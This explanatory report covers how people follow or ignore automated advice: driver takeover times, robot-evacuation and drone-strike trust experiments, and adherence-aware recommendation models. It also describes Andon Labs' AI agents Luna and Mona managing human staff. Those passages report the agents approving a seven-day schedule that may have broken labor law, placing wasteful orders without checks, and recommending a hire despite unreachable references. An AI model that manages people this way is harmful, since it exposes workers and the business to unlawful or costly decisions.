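Conditional automation doesn't require drivers to watch the road constantly, but they have to resume driving in time. In a 2017 simulator experiment with 26 drivers, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control after a request in non-urgent situations. At 70 mph, a car travels about 200 feet in the shorter time and half a mile in the longer. Drivers who were busy with another task responded more slowly and less predictably.

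Drivers would probably react faster in an emergency, so these figures don't show that a car must always give 26 seconds' notice. But the wide range is a problem for designers, who have to allow for slow drivers as well as average ones. To give even ten seconds' notice at 70 mph, a car has to detect about 1,000 ft in advance that it will need help. In the Mountain View crash, Autopilot gave no sign that anything was wrong.

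Takeover times also measure when a driver takes back control, which may be before they understand what is happening. A driver who has been reading can grab the wheel within two seconds and still not know which lane is blocked. The three-second responses in the IIHS study are even less informative about takeovers, because those drivers only had to nudge the wheel.

### Is supervised automation safer?

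Manufacturers can reply that crashes like these are rare, and that drivers without assistance also get distracted. Tesla told Fortune (2019) that its data showed drivers using Autopilot "remain safer than those operating without assistance". This could be true even if many drivers supervise the system badly, because the automation may prevent more crashes than their inattention causes.

A simple comparison of crash rates can't establish it, however, because people use these systems mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Suppose, as a made-up example, that automation makes crashes 20% more frequent on every type of road.

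| | Crashes per million miles on highways | Crashes per million miles on other roads | Share of miles on highways | Crashes per million miles overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driver alone** | 1.0 | 4.0 | 40% | 2.8 |
| **Supervised automation** | 1.2 | 4.8 | 90% | 1.6 |

The automation appears to cut crashes by more than 40%, although it makes every road more dangerous. A fair test would compare driving with and without the automation on the same types of road, in the same weather and at the same time of day, with similar drivers in cars of similar age. Both groups of cars would also need the same automatic emergency braking, since a car can have that without steering itself. The test would also have to count crashes that happened just after the automation switched off.

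The public data fall well short of this. Manufacturers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they don't always know about them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the board's investigators. In 2017 the board asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report the miles that people drive with automation on. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without that figure. The board gave up on the recommendation in 2026, after years of what it considered unacceptable inaction.

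The reports that do reach the public can be hard to use. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes heavily redacted records of three deaths that came to light in November. FSD, or Full Self-Driving, is Tesla's more capable system, which also needs supervision. According to the records, one of the two systems was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes the same problem with a fatal crash in October. Investigators cannot tell from the fact that a system was on whether it prompted the driver or how the driver responded.

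A car with supervised automation could be safer overall than an unassisted driver and still cause deaths that a better camera would prevent, so even good evidence that it is safer would not show that its monitoring is adequate. Manufacturers could test the monitoring directly, because they can change the prompts through software. For example, Ford could randomly assign cars to a timer that resets after a 0.2-second glance or one that resets only after a two-second glance.

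Such a trial would need about 1,500 crashes in each group to reliably detect a 10% difference. If cars had one serious crash per million miles and covered 12,000 miles a year, the trial would have to follow 125,000 cars in each group for a year. Tesla's recall covered eight times as many cars as both groups combined, but Tesla offered all of them the same update, so there was no comparison group.

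## Experiments on following and ignoring robots and AI advisers

Researchers who build an adviser know how good its advice is and can vary that quality from one person to the next. Their experiments seem to contradict each other. In a US Army study, people followed an AI adviser in only about a third of the rounds of a game, although even its worst version chose about as well as they did. In experiments in Georgia and California, most people followed robots that gave random advice or had just lost their way. People who were unsure of their own judgment deferred more, which explains part of the difference. Stress and danger may explain more of it, but the evidence is indirect.

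### An adviser that players had to ask

In the Army experiment, reported in *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019), 529 people played an online game called the Diner's Dilemma. Three diners eat together day after day and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. The table shows how many points the player gets in a round.

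| The other two order | Player orders hotdog | Player orders lobster |
|---|---|---|
| **Two hotdogs** | 20.00 | 24.00 |
| **One of each** | 12.00 | 17.14 |
| **Two lobsters** | 8.57 | 13.33 |

Lobster always earns more in a single round. But the other diners, which were computer programs, tended to copy the player's previous order. If they copied every time, a player who stuck to hotdogs would get 20 points a round and one who stuck to lobster would get 13.33. If each copied only half the time, hotdogs would earn an average of

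0.25 × 20 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 8.57 ≈ 13.1

and lobster would earn

0.25 × 24 + 0.5 × 17.14 + 0.25 × 13.33 ≈ 17.9

The player therefore had to work out how often the others copied, which changed between the three games.

The adviser, the "Dining Guru", did this calculation from information that was also on the player's screen. It gave a recommendation only when the player moved the mouse over its picture. The researchers made 12 versions by combining three features:

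- **Errors:** The adviser had accurate copying rates, or rates that were wrong by up to 25 or up to 50 percentage points. With the largest errors, its recommendation flipped almost every round.
- **Effort:** It worked automatically, or the player first had to estimate the copying rates and enter them with sliders.
- **Explanation:** It did or did not show a chart of the points each dish should earn.

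Players chose the better dish 59% of the time. The error-free adviser would have chosen it only 78% of the time because it had little information in the early rounds. The worst version would have chosen it 60% of the time, so on average players would have lost nothing by following even that version.

Players followed the adviser in 33% of rounds. The Army Research Laboratory's press release, *Most people overlook artificial intelligence despite flawless advice* (2019), reported that two-thirds of decisions disagreed with the AI "regardless of the number of errors in the suggestions". Both parts of this claim are misleading. A player who ignored the advice and tossed a coin would match it half the time. The figure could be as low as 33% because a round counted as following the advice only if the player had looked at it, so much of the "disagreement" probably came from players who never looked.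 Errors did reduce adherence when players had to use the sliders. They made no clear difference when the adviser worked automatically, but its mistakes were then harder to notice.

Players may have been sensible not to ask. They took about five seconds per round and received $3 for finishing, and the researchers thought the players probably saw little harm in a bad choice. Like the computer users Herley defended, they had little to gain from the extra effort.

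Before the game, players rated their familiarity with games of this kind. Those who claimed more familiarity followed the adviser less, although they knew the rules less well and made slightly worse choices. Yet they said afterwards that they trusted it more. Schaffer and colleagues suggest that these players thought the advice was good but their own judgment was better, or that they were being polite. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to everything, which would raise their scores for both familiarity and trust.

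Explanations raised adherence from about 30% to 40% among the quarter of players who claimed the least familiarity, but had no clear effect among the rest. Among players who claimed the most familiarity, those who saw explanations were less aware of what was happening in the game. Explaining advice may therefore not persuade confident users to follow it.

### A robot that had just lost its way

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested a physical robot in a mock fire. According to *In emergencies, should you trust a robot?* (2016), the 42 volunteers were mostly college students who did not know the purpose of the study. The robot led each of them to a meeting room. Georgia Tech reports that, for some, it first went to the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off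 an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, they saw the robot pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the marked exit they had come in through.

In the main experiment, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, including 13 who had seen it lose its way minutes earlier. Algorithm aversion would predict that people who had seen the robot fail would be less likely to follow it. But because this group was so small, the true share of people who would follow a robot they had seen fail could be as low as about 75%.

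The other 16 volunteers took part in smaller tests of more serious failures. An experimenter told some of them that the robot had broken down. In one test the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible way out, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 used the marked exit. Since all 26 in the main experiment followed it, 11 of these 16 must have too.

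Going to the back exit was not clearly a mistake. The machine was called an "Emergency Guide Robot", there was smoke in the hallway, and a robot that can't find a meeting room might still be able to identify the safest way out. People who reasoned this way were at least distinguishing between the robot's functions, as Lee and See recommend. Staying with a robot that points into a dark room is much harder to defend.

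CBS News reported that the researchers believed people saw the robot as an authority and were more likely to trust it under the stress of a fire. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment had no group that followed the same robot without the smoke and alarm.

### Random advice about a missile strike

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied advice that people could not check. Participants, first at the University of California, Merced, and later online, controlled a simulated drone. In each of 12 trials they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall, with no time limit, which symbol it had carried.

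A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but it did not analyze the pictures. It disagreed in half of the trials, whether or not the participant was right.

| | Laboratory, 135 students | Online, 423 adults |
|---|---|---|
| **First answers that were correct** | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| **Answers people reversed when the robot disagreed** | 58.3% | 67.3% |
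| **Correct answers after the robot disagreed** | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The university's press release rounded these results, reporting that people changed two-thirds of their decisions and that their accuracy fell from about 70% to 50%. That drop applies only to trials in which the robot disagreed with them. When it agreed, people almost always kept their answer, so accuracy over all trials fell to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

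In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer when the robot disagreed had initially rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, compared with 49 for those who switched. The online results were similar. These ratings are better evidence about confidence than those from the Army game, because participants rated their confidence in each answer rather than their general familiarity with a type of game.

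Holbrook and colleagues thought that participants might have concluded from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. But 12 trials without feedback are too few to show this reliably. A person who is right 70% of the time should agree with a robot that is right 90% of the time in about 8 trials out of 12, if their errors are unrelated:

12 × (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 7.9

The random robot agreed in 6. The excellent robot would also agree in 6 or fewer about one time in five, so a participant had little reason to conclude that the random robot was useless.

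Participants had even less reason to think the robot was better at the task than they were, yet the online group rated its ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. If they believed the robot was better, it was sensible to defer to it when unsure, much as physicians have abandoned correct answers for a language model's wrong ones. The participants' mistake was to believe this just because the robot said it could process such images and seemed competent.

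When the robot disagreed with them, participants were less willing to reverse an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy". This gave civilians some protection from the robot's errors, but participants still reversed most of the disputed answers.

### Past the exit in virtual reality

Late in 2026, researchers at Merced reported a virtual-reality experiment in which many people followed a robot past a safe exit. Nearly three in five followed it even after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes, according to the Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). A Korean news report, Hong's *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (2026), gives more details of the study, which appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*.

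About 300 students explored a detailed virtual copy of a real laboratory. Their robot guide took two wrong turns and acknowledged each one. Then a fire or a shooting began. In the fire, participants smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt warmth from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it.

Overall, 59% of participants passed a safe exit or hiding place and went towards the flames or gunfire. The share was 69% with a humanlike robot and 49% with a robot of another shape. Since 59% is midway between these figures, the two groups were probably about equal in size, with about 150 people each. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of that size.

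When the robot switched off and stopped guiding participants, all of them went to safety or hid. Not knowing where to go therefore can't explain why so many followed it. The effect of its earlier mistakes is less clear, because measuring that requires a comparison with a robot that made none. Admitting the mistakes may even have increased people's trust in it. Holbrook and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people rated a robot that reacted emotionally to its own error as more trustworthy than a neutral robot that made no error.

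The researchers attribute this to extreme stress, which they say narrows people's attention and makes them want to rely on others, including a machine they see as a well-meaning companion. Participants who generally liked robots were more likely to follow, which fits this explanation but doesn't show that stress was the cause.

### Why the results differ

The settings differ in so many ways that comparing the headline figures can't show which difference mattered.

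| | Army game | Mock fire | Drone task | Virtual emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Time pressure** | None imposed | Smoke and an alarm | Brief pictures, but no limit on answering | Fire or gunfire |
| **What people knew** | All the facts the adviser used | The way they had come in | What they remembered from a glimpse | The rooms they had just explored |
| **Visible alternative** | The other dish | A marked exit | None they could check | A safe exit or hiding place |
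| **Physical presence** | Picture on a screen | Real robot | Real robot or screen | Virtual robot |
| **How often people followed** | 33% of rounds | 37 of 42 people | 58–67% of disputed answers | 59% of people |

Physical presence is the easiest difference to assess, because Holbrook and colleagues tested it directly. Half of their laboratory participants worked with a life-size robot and half with a projection of it, and there was no clear difference in how often the two groups reversed their answers. The robots in the later study were virtual, and most people still followed them.

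Humanlike design mattered much more in the virtual emergencies than in the drone task. In the online drone task, people reversed 67.9% of disputed answers with the humanlike robot and 65.1% with a machine that gave its opinion in a text box. In virtual reality, the gap was 20 percentage points. It might be larger because of the danger, or because appearance matters more when people walk behind a robot than when they compare pictures with it.

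In some emergencies, people can see a crowd to follow instead of a robot. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot's directions differed from the movement of an animated crowd. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave explanations, whereas in the Army game explanations worked only on those who claimed the least familiarity.

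In both the Army game and the drone task, more confident people followed the machine's advice less. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers did not vary confidence in either study. Holbrook and colleagues could test whether better knowledge makes people resist the robot by showing some participants the pictures for longer.

The argument that time pressure and danger lead people to trust faulty robots rests mostly on comparing separate experiments. CBS News reported that people were less likely to trust a faulty robot in simulations without an emergency. In *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026), 50 people talked and made decisions with a humanoid robot called Pepper, and its errors made them more suspicious.

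Urgency alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people follow a machine. *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) tested people in virtual mazes that simulated an evacuation and found that a robot's poor performance greatly reduced their trust in it. Airline crews have only seconds to respond to a collision-avoidance order, yet many don't comply. Crews also have their own view of the situation and often a controller's instructions. This fits the idea that people follow a machine most readily when they have no other information to act on.

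The Army's players had to ask for advice, while the robots gave theirs unprompted, and this difference may matter as much as any in the table. Players asked more often when the adviser worked automatically than when they had to set the sliders, so effort does affect how often people seek advice. Penda's clinicians likewise often skipped the first version of their tool, which required a click.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest giving AI advice only on request, to make people think for themselves and rely on it less. That might have helped in the drone task, but the Army game shows the risk that people may not ask for good advice either.

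### The limits of simulated danger

Researchers cannot ethically put volunteers in a real fire, and realistic mock evacuations are hard to arrange. In *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2023) used virtual reality because of these difficulties and because it lets researchers record details such as how close a person stays to the robot. They report that participants took the simulated crisis seriously.

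People can take a simulated emergency seriously without believing they are in danger. A student who smells smoke from a device around their neck knows that the university will not let them get hurt. They may also treat the robot's instructions as the experimenter's. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which people followed a robot partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment.

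The result with the switched-off robot doesn't rule out that people followed the robot out of politeness or curiosity. A cooperative participant would follow the robot when it told them to and act out an escape when it didn't. Researchers could test this by paying a bonus to everyone who gets out safely. If far fewer people then followed the robot into the fire, those motives probably explained much of the original effect.

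People may also see a virtual robot differently from a real one. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), participants in the virtual version of a task described the robot as a collaborator, while those in the real version played down its autonomy. This suggests virtual reality could exaggerate how much people trust robots. However, the mock fire at Georgia Tech used a real robot, and an even larger share of people followed it.

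Most of these samples also consisted of students or online volunteers. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their drone task was not particularly stressful, and that soldiers, police officers or emergency medical staff might respond differently. Trained people in real danger have made the opposite mistake, as the Superjet's captain did when he switched off a correct warning.

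## Shop workers managed by an AI agent

Unlike the robots and advisers in those experiments, a manager usually has power over the people it instructs, because staff who ignore instructions can lose their jobs. In 2026 the startup Andon Labs put AI agents in charge of human staff at a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. One shop worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the agent did not enforce its own lateness rule until people at the company told it to look the rule up. At the café, staff rightly objected to some of the agent's orders.

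### The agents and their employer

Andon Labs had used AI agents to run vending machines, but wrote in its launch post that this was "too easy" for newer models (quoted in FeedBagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). The company therefore signed a three-year lease on a shop and handed it to Luna, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that Luna received a corporate credit card, internet access and $100,000 to design the shop, choose the stock and hire workers. Luna also has email, a phone line and security cameras, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). The shop, Andon Market, opened on 1 April, selling books, candles, prints and games.

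Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, has run Andon Café in Stockholm since mid-April. It handles everything from hiring to stock, while baristas make and serve the coffee. To find a barista, it advertised the job, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Daily Sabah reported early on that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000, mostly because of one-time setup costs.

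Luna's staff legally work for Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. The company wrote in its launch post that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", but added "For now" (Fortune, 2026). Luna can write rules and set shifts, but only the company can end someone's employment.

### Seventeen late arrivals

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before hiring the employee it later recommended dismissing. Under the handbook's rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. The fullest account of what followed comes from TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarized an article in The Decoder. One day, when the employee was working alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The employee also bought snacks with the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.

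Luna recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals. It was also slow to act because, in Andon Labs' words, the handbook had "disappeared" from its memory. A language model works only from the text it is given at each step, so an agent that runs for months typically has to store older material and search for it later. Luna had written the rule but did not look it up when the employee was late.

The employee had almost certainly passed the threshold for a warning. The shop had been open for about 135 days when Andon Labs announced the dismissal, which is less than five 30-day periods. Someone who was late no more than twice in each period could have been late at most 10 times, so if at least 11 of the 17 late arrivals were unexcused, three of them must have fallen within 30 days of each other. But the six that Luna recorded could have been far enough apart to stay below the threshold. If Luna had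 remembered the rule but checked it only against its own records, it might still not have found that a warning was due.

| Stage | What people did | What Luna did |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the hire** | | Wrote the handbook |
| **During the 23 shifts** | The employee arrived late 17 times | Recorded six late arrivals and let the others pass |
| **First prompt** | Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the employee was "really the right fit" | Found the handbook and proposed a warning |
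| **Second prompt** | Andon Labs pointed out that formal talks, including a written warning, had already taken place | Reviewed the full record and recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative |
| **Dismissal** | Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and dismissed the employee | Advised that a person should handle the conversation |

Accounts of the earlier warnings differ. Stan reports that Luna had issued progressively stronger warnings and arranged extra training. But TechFeed mentions an earlier Andon Labs report that Luna and Mona together had let 27 unexcused late arrivals pass without a warning. Both could be true if the warnings came after that report. If Luna issued the warnings itself, it had lost track of them as well as the handbook.

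Luna's first proposal may have been strict enough, given what it knew. Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* says Luna proposed a formal warning, which the handbook required before dismissal. But TechFeed says Luna proposed only a verbal warning, which would have been weaker than its own rule required. The second prompt then gave Luna a fact that justified changing its answer.

The first prompt is harder to defend as a test of Luna's judgment, because asking a manager whether a worker is "really the right fit" suggests that the answer may be no. Andon Labs said that, to its knowledge, this was the first time an AI boss had fired a human employee. The company acknowledged having to remind Luna to act, but it also chose the case, worded the question and corrected the first answer. The people who reviewed the recommendation had helped to produce it, so their review was not much of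 an independent check.

### Two failures

The employee's lateness and Luna's failure to respond to it need separate explanations. The lateness may have had little to do with AI, since some people would be late under any manager, and a coworker told Pirate Wires (2026) that the employee was unreliable and strange to work with.

Luna's leniency might still have made the problem worse. The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* reports that Luna answered late arrivals with "no worries". An employee who hears that often enough may reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies. Drivers similarly learned how little movement of the wheel their cars would accept. But nobody knows whether this employee would have arrived on time if Luna had issued a warning after the third late arrival.

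Better evidence that the leniency came from the agents is that it extended beyond one employee. Luna and Mona approved all 26 leave requests. Luna granted days off even when this meant closing the shop, so the leniency hurt the shop even when workers had asked permission and broken no rule.

Luna also failed to follow its own advice when it looked for a replacement. It recommended an applicant despite several warning signs. When Andon Labs tested the same decision 21 times across several models, every run recommended hiring. After the company reminded the models of the previous employee's behavior, 18 of the 21 runs recommended checking references first. Luna then couldn't reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and recommended hiring them anyway, as did 17 of the 21 test runs. The applicant was turned down only because Andon Labs insisted on at least one reference.

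### The same case with other models

Andon Labs also replayed the dismissal case with seven models, three times each. Four recommended dismissal every time, and GPT-5.6 Terra never did. After someone on X predicted that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, would not fire the employee, the company tested that model, which recommended dismissal in 20% of runs. Andon Labs concluded that the most advanced models would have reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones would have been less likely to recommend dismissal.

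Three runs are weak evidence about any one model. A model that recommends dismissal half the time has a one-in-eight chance of doing so in all three runs, and the same chance of never doing so. It is unlikely that four models out of seven would have been unanimous by luck if each recommended dismissal half the time, so the overall leaning towards dismissal is probably real, though the link with ability is less certain.

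The replay also doesn't settle whether dismissal was the best decision. Luna's alternative was a two-week improvement plan, and nobody will find out whether it would have worked.

More importantly, these results show only what a model recommends when it is given a case to decide. Luna's main failure was not treating the late arrivals as a problem that needed a decision. To test for that, Andon Labs would have to give each model several weeks of ordinary shop business with occasional late arrivals and see which models raised the problem unprompted.

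### What Luna lacked as a manager

One of Luna's part-time workers told Pirate Wires, "It's the easiest job I've ever had", and described his boss as "a damn near non-entity". A manager who works in the shop sees who comes in late without having to check. Luna had cameras, but they didn't give it the same presence.

It also lacked initiative. In Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, the agent, Luna, writes that it makes most decisions alone and asks "the Board" when it runs into a broken tool, a missing capability or a strategic uncertainty. A late employee causes none of these. The shop still opens eventually and nothing returns an error, so the agent has no obvious reason to ask for help.

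Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier". That seems likely, since the worker was late to nearly three-quarters of their shifts, but it is only his opinion, because the company had no similar shop with a human manager for comparison.

The workers could lose their jobs, but that was up to the company, not the agent. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026) reports that Felix Carson, another of the shop's workers, said the arrangement sickened him but he needed the job. Guaranteed pay protects workers like him from an agent's mistakes. It probably also makes the agent's rules less of a threat, particularly if the agent has never applied them.

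The shop has lost money, but it is unclear how much of the loss was due to leniency. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* reports that the shop's balance fell from $100,000 to $61,200, a loss of $38,800. The Hustle put the loss at $62,000, apparently confusing the money left with the money lost. Rent is $7,500 a month, so four months' rent would account for $30,000 of the loss if it was paid from the same balance. Luna also bought 1,000 toilet-seat covers and listed them as merchandise, and it often reordered products that weren't selling. The worker who spoke to Pirate Wires was more worried about the shop's failure to make money than about his coworker's dismissal.

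### Eggs for a café without a stove

In Stockholm, the staff's willingness to contradict their manager, Mona, was useful. In its first week of ordering stock, Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), quoting Andon Labs' account, adds that Mona responded to fresh tomatoes spoiling by ordering 22.5 kg of canned ones for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed its odder purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

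The baristas had information about the kitchen that Mona lacked, so overriding Mona protected the oven and perhaps the person who would have opened it. But they could not prevent the spending on the eggs, because Mona had bought them before anyone in the kitchen could object.

Staff can stop a bad order only if the agent needs them to carry it out. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. Those orders went straight to the supplier. Mona also missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. A barista had to come in on his day off for one that arrived at 5 a.m. His help kept the café supplied and reduced what Mona's mistake cost the business.

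An agent that treated every refusal as misconduct would discourage workers from making the corrections the café needed. In San Francisco, Luna recommended dismissal partly because instructions had been ignored. Whether that was fair depends on what the instructions were. Luna had once approved a seven-day working week that may have broken California labor law, and a worker would have had good reason to refuse such a schedule.

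Lateness is different, because the employee usually has no reason to think the opening time is wrong. A manager can reasonably insist on punctuality and still want staff to speak up about the eggs. Luna and Mona seem to have been lenient about both, which was useful when the agent had made a mistake but harmful when the worker was at fault.

### Two sites and one company

Andon Labs called the dismissal "a single event". Luna had hired only three people by then, so one unreliable worker could dominate the results. The company also designed the experiment, wrote the main account of it and benefits from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing the startup. That is a good reason to doubt how typical the published episodes are, though a company seeking only to promote its agent would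 be unlikely to publicize the eggs.

None of the accounts gives an adherence rate for either site. They describe the orders that went wrong, but routine compliance, such as a barista restocking the milk when Mona asks, doesn't get reported. The incidents with the eggs and the late arrivals therefore can't show whether people obey an AI manager more or less often than a human one.

The workers also knew that they were part of an experiment and that people at Andon Labs were responsible for the agent. Andon Labs said in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that its vending-machine network was small enough for staff to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. People would find it much harder to watch a thousand shops this closely, and an agent that forgot its rules could go uncorrected for longer.

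There is little other evidence from 2026 on people who take daily orders from a language model. The Amazon managers who bypassed their staffing software had a narrower tool, and their company was pressing them to obey it. Delivery companies have used algorithms to dismiss workers for years, according to InternetUA, so an automated manager's threats can be credible if the employer backs them. Andon Labs deliberately kept the power to dismiss staff for itself. If it gave Luna and Mona that power, staff might arrive on time more often, but a barista would also have more to fear from refusing to put eggs in the oven.

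## Designing advice for people who may not follow it

The accounts of Andon Labs' shop and café don't show how often the staff followed the agents' orders. A designer who knows how often people comply can use that rate to choose what a machine should recommend, because the best advice for someone who always complies can be bad for someone who complies half the time. Game theorists have instead worked out which advice a rational person would follow. Neither approach makes people better at telling good advice from bad. The usual ways of trying to do that are to explain the advice or make people decide before they see it, and these have a mixed record.

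### When the best decision is bad advice

The successor to TCAS is based on a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each action brings a reward and leads to a next *state* with known probabilities. A *policy* is a rule that specifies an action for every state, and the best policy has the highest average total reward. Following it can mean less reward now in order to reach a better state later.

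Software that solves such a problem normally assumes that someone will carry out the whole policy. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet drop that assumption. In their model, a person follows each recommendation with probability θ, the adherence rate, and otherwise does what they usually do. What the person actually carries out is a mixture:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual policy

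Suppose, as a made-up example, that a task has up to two steps. At the first step people usually make a safe choice, which pays 6 and ends the task. A bold choice leads to a second step, where the advised action pays 10 and the usual action pays 0. Software that takes compliance for granted will recommend the bold choice and expect 10. But a person with adherence rate θ reaches the second step with probability θ, and then earns the 10 with probability θ again, so the advice is worth

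θ × 10θ + (1 − θ) × 6 = 10θ² + 6(1 − θ)

This beats 6 only if θ is above 0.6.

| Adherence rate θ | Value of advising the bold choice | Value of the best advice |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1** | 5.5 | 6 |
| **0.3** | 5.1 | 6 |
| **0.5** | 5.5 | 6 |
| **0.8** | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| **1** | 10 | 10 |

A person who follows half the advice would do better with none, because the advice leads them into a situation they usually handle badly. More compliance can make things worse. If a training course raised θ from 0.1 to 0.3, the payoff would fall from 5.5 to 5.1, and a manager might conclude that the course or the advice had failed.

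Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this kind of loss has no upper limit. For any adherence rate between 0 and 1, they can construct a problem in which recommending the best policy leaves people worse off than their usual habits would, by any chosen amount. The losses in their simulations were smaller than in this worst case. In a machine-repair simulation, advice that didn't account for adherence lost up to 13.34% of the achievable reward when the person's habit was never to repair the machine. In a simplified medical problem with three drug doses, the largest loss was 6.52% when the usual choice was always the low dose and almost zero when it was always the high dose. A designer therefore needs to know what people do when they ignore the advice as well as how often they ignore it.

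Finding the best advice is no harder than solving the original problem. The designer replaces each action with a recommendation to take it, which the person follows with probability θ and otherwise ignores in favor of the usual action. This gives a new Markov decision process, which standard methods can solve. In the example, recommending the right action at the second step is worth 10θ. At the first step, the software compares 10θ² + 6(1 − θ) with 6, and it recommends the safe choice whenever θ is below 0.6.

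With advice chosen this way, more compliance never makes the result worse. The result is also never worse than under people's usual policy, since the software can always recommend what they already do. The best advice changes in jumps as θ rises, and above some level it is the same as the best decision. In the machine-repair problem that level was 0.88, so a designer whose users comply 90% of the time could have given advice as if they always complied.

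Designers can also ignore noncompliance when one decision doesn't affect the next, as when a doctor treats a series of unrelated patients. A doctor who ignores the advice misses an opportunity with that patient but doesn't leave the next one worse off.

### What a single adherence rate hides

An adherence rate of 50% can mean that everyone follows half the advice or that half the people follow all of it. In the second case, advising the bold choice is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, because everyone who takes it also follows through. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's formula assumes that people decide separately at each step whether to comply. A designer who applied it to a population in which half the people always comply and half never do would recommend the safe choice and lose 2 points per person. Designers can't tell from an average override rate which of these populations they have.

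Adherence can also differ between steps. Suppose people follow the first recommendation with probability θ₁ and the second with probability θ₂. Advising the bold choice then beats advising the safe one whenever θ₂ is above 0.6, whatever θ₁ is. The designer mainly needs to find out whether people who have accepted the first piece of advice will accept the next one. The airline crews' poor responses to changed collision-avoidance orders suggest that they may not. The network that predicts pilots' responses from the details of each encounter supplies this kind of information, which a single θ does not.

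People also follow advice partway. *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) gives every possible action its own probability, depending on the advice and the situation. This can represent a driver who accelerates less than the car advises, or a household that turns the thermostat down by one degree when the advice was three. The designer needs much more data to estimate many probabilities instead of one.

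A more basic limitation is that the mixture model treats disobedience as random, so a person is no more likely to ignore bad advice than good advice. If the recommended policy is the best one, departures from it can only do harm. The model reasonably describes a packer who takes a bigger box to save effort, but not a merchant who has heard from a supplier that a new part is selling.

### The option to give no advice

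In *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) let adherence vary with both the situation and the advice. In their model, the machine can also give no advice, in which case the person acts as usual.

Giving no advice can be better even when the machine has identified the right action. In this model, the adherence rate is the total probability that a person takes an action when advised to. If someone would take the right action 80% of the time without advice but only 70% of the time with it, the machine should not advise them.

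Chen and colleagues also penalize the machine by β for each piece of advice, because constant advice is annoying. They prove that the machine will then advise only when advising now and continuing to advise well gains at least β over giving no further advice. A user who can't say how large β should be can instead set a limit, such as three recommendations in 20 steps.

In the model, a system may stay silent because the person is already doing well or because the person is unlikely to listen. The second reason is more worrying because it could suppress a warning for the people who most need it. Whether it does depends on the stakes. A 5% chance that someone heeds a warning and survives far outweighs the annoyance of receiving it, as long as the designer has put a realistic value on survival.

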